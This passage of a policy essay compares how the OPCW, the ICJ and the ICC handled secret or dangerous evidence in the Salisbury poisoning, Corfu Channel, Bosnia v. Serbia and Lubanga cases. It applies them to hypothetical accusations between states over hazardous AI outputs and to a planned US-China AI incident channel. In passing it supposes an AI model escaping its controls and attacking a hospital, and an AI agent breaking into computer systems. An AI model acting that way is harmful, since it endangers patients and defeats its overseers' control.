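Russia is a member state, so it could read the full report, whereas Iran could only look at documents on a screen. Russia would have learned nothing dangerous from the report if it had made the nerve agent, and its chemists could look for mistakes if it hadn't. But more than 180 other governments could learn the structure of a chemical weapon from the report. The secrecy also didn't last, because in November 2019 the members added this class of chemicals to the treaty's published lists, partly on a Russian proposal.

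The OPCW had confirmed the chemical's identity, but not who had made or used it. In a statement that the OPCW published, British diplomats argued that the chemical's high purity pointed to a highly sophisticated laboratory. That inference is reasonable, but Russia isn't the only country with such a laboratory. Chemists can also use impurities to work out how somebody made a batch, so a very pure sample may offer fewer clues to its origin.

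Russia had demanded samples in March before it would answer Britain's questions. It pointed out that the treaty gives a member ten days to answer a request for clarification, while Britain had given it little more than one day. Britain refused to hand over any samples. An inspected state usually has a right to a portion of each sample, but this didn't help Russia because the inspected state in Salisbury was Britain, its accuser.

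On 4 April Russia asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to support a joint inquiry with Britain. Six members voted in favour, including China and Iran, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. British diplomats called the proposal "perverse" because the suspect would have helped run the investigation. They had a point about the inquiry, but the objection is weaker for the samples, because a government can test a sample without controlling anyone else's investigation.

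### Whom did the chemists persuade?

Most of Britain's supporters had made up their minds before the OPCW reported its laboratories' results. By the end of March, more than 20 countries had expelled over 100 Russian diplomats. Most of these countries belonged to NATO or the EU, and Britain had shown its allies some of its intelligence. They also knew that a British inquiry had blamed the Russian state for killing another former Russian officer, Alexander Litvinenko, in London in 2006. They based their decision on Russia's record and their trust in Britain.

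The Executive Council also voted eight days before the public summary appeared. The 17 members that abstained may have been waiting for the results or may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with either side. In June the treaty's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Chemical attacks in Syria probably influenced that vote more than the Salisbury report did, though the report may have persuaded some members.

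The results were more useful for narrowing the argument. Once several laboratories had found the same nerve agent, Russia had little to gain from arguing that Britain had misidentified it. Instead, Russian officials stressed that other countries could have made the agent. The OPCW (2018) found the same agent in samples from a second British poisoning that summer, in which Dawn Sturgess died.

Secrecy about the procedure still caused trouble. Two days after the public summary appeared, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical that incapacitates people. The OPCW's director-general replied that the OPCW had put a chemical related to BZ in a control sample to test the laboratories, and that it had nothing to do with Salisbury. The public had not known about the control, so the explanation looked like an excuse to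 some people.

The same thing could happen in a blind re-grading of AI answers. If a grader's score for a dangerous control leaked, either side could present it as the score for the disputed answer. The custodian could prevent this by announcing beforehand that there will be controls and publishing a commitment to the list. If someone misused a score, the custodian could then prove which answer it belonged to.

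### What international courts do about missing evidence

The ICJ's first case concerned evidence that only the accused state could have obtained. In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. In its 1949 judgment, the court held that a victim in this position may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, because the other state exclusively controls the territory. But the inferences must leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

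The court relied on evidence rather than assuming the worst about Albania. It appointed naval experts, who visited the coast and concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. Albania had also kept a close watch on the channel. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned ships, but it did not find that Albania had laid them.

Britain had secrets too, and refused to give the court certain orders on grounds of naval secrecy. The court declined to hold the refusal against it, and the judges based their conclusions on how the ships had behaved. This was reasonable because other people had witnessed the ships' movements. It would not be possible with a secret AI answer, because the text is the event in dispute.

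In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the accused state held the secret documents. Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the 1990s war and wanted the full minutes of a council that had directed Serbia's military policy. Serbia had given the minutes to the UN tribunal that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, but on condition that parts stayed secret, so Bosnia had only redacted copies.

Bosnia asked the ICJ to order Serbia to produce the full text. The court declined, noting that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, much of it from the tribunal. Bosnia also suggested that the judges could draw their own conclusions from Serbia's refusal. They noted this, but the judgment doesn't show that they did so. They required "fully conclusive" evidence for a charge this serious. They found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but had not committed it or been complicit in it.

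The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the judges should have demanded the documents or put Serbia at some disadvantage for withholding them. His criticism seems right, because the court set a very high standard of proof and left the accuser without the full minutes, which might have been its best evidence.

If an accused state held the logs of its own AI model and refused to produce them, a court following *Corfu Channel* might draw inferences from other evidence. If the court followed *Bosnia v. Serbia* instead, it might draw no conclusion from the refusal and still demand near-certain proof.

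The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, was stricter in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using child soldiers. Prosecutors had obtained more than 200 documents, mostly from the UN, by promising to keep them confidential. Some might have helped Lubanga, but the prosecutors couldn't show them to him, and the UN wouldn't let even the judges read its documents. The court's rules allowed such promises only for material that would lead to new evidence. In June 2008 the judges halted the case because a fair trial was impossible.

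The UN and the other suppliers then agreed to let the judges read everything. The judges lifted the stay in November, the trial began in January 2009, and the court convicted Lubanga in 2012. By halting the case, the judges got access in five months, while ElBaradei's appeals to the IAEA's members failed. But the IAEA needed its members' help for inspections worldwide, and a government that feared disclosure could have stopped supplying information.

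### Who should get to read the answer?

In each of these disputes, someone had to decide who else could read the evidence, or what to do if nobody else could. The same choices would arise if one state accused another over an AI's answer.

| Choice | Where it was tried | Advantage | Problem with a dangerous AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share it with all members | Salisbury | Every government can ask its own experts | Almost 200 governments receive the dangerous text |
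| Share it with the accused | Iran, on a screen only | The accused can spot mistakes that others miss | It may expose a spy |
| Rely on a trusted secretariat | The IAEA's 2011 report | Few new people read the evidence | Other states must trust the staff's judgement |
| Give it less weight | Lubanga, where the judges stopped the case | The accuser has a reason to disclose more | A state may escape blame for a real breach |

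The Salisbury arrangement would not work as well for an AI's answer, which may contain instructions and not just a chemical structure. Sharing the answer with the accused state alone is less dangerous, at least if that state's own model wrote it, because its laboratory could presumably get a similar answer again. But if the charge is false and the answer came from elsewhere, the accuser would give a rival new information.

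A secretariat could hold the answer and let a few experts from the accused state read it on site. They would have more time with it than Iran had with the documents, but they couldn't take a copy away. The accused state would have to trust that the secretariat isn't working for its rival, though. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A rival state would be unlikely to give a secretariat with a similar history access to an AI model.

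Governments that hear an accusation can give secret evidence less weight without anyone else having to see it. They could refuse to impose sanctions based on a score alone if the accuser won't even reveal what kind of user its graders imagined. This doesn't require a treaty, but the accuser's allies may not want to do it.

### What AI agreements provide so far

No international AI agreement appears to set out what an accuser must show an accused state. In September 2026, the United States and China came closest to creating a forum for discussing this when they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the US statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

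Neither statement explained what would count as an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted it was also unclear what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested one trigger might be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. He thought both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He also expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

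A warning is easier to send than an accusation. If an American model escaped its controls and attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could warn Beijing without showing it the model's code or output. If Beijing accused Washington of using AI to build a forbidden weapon, Beijing would need to offer evidence. It could still send the less hazardous parts of that evidence through the channel, such as the date, the model's name, the rubric and the kind of user the graders had in mind.

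On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help if it led to a shared rubric, since each country would then know in advance what the other meant by "dangerous". But sharing methods doesn't oblige either country to show how it reached a particular grade.

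Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials still had to settle the details of the channel, and that Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI during the visit. Relations then worsened over American chip controls and a US warning to companies about doing business in China. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that the two presidents still expected to meet again in Miami in December.

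Other international bodies have narrower jobs. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025 to assess research on non-military AI, but gave it no power to investigate accusations. A network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024 without China, has run joint tests of AI models, so its members have some practice in comparing one another's results. The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose, and they need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

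After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement is closer to a red line, but the best evidence of a breach would probably be the accused military's own records, which it would be very reluctant to show anyone. A court could use the reasoning in *Corfu Channel* to draw an inference without those records. But neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's authority in advance, so either could keep such a case out of court.
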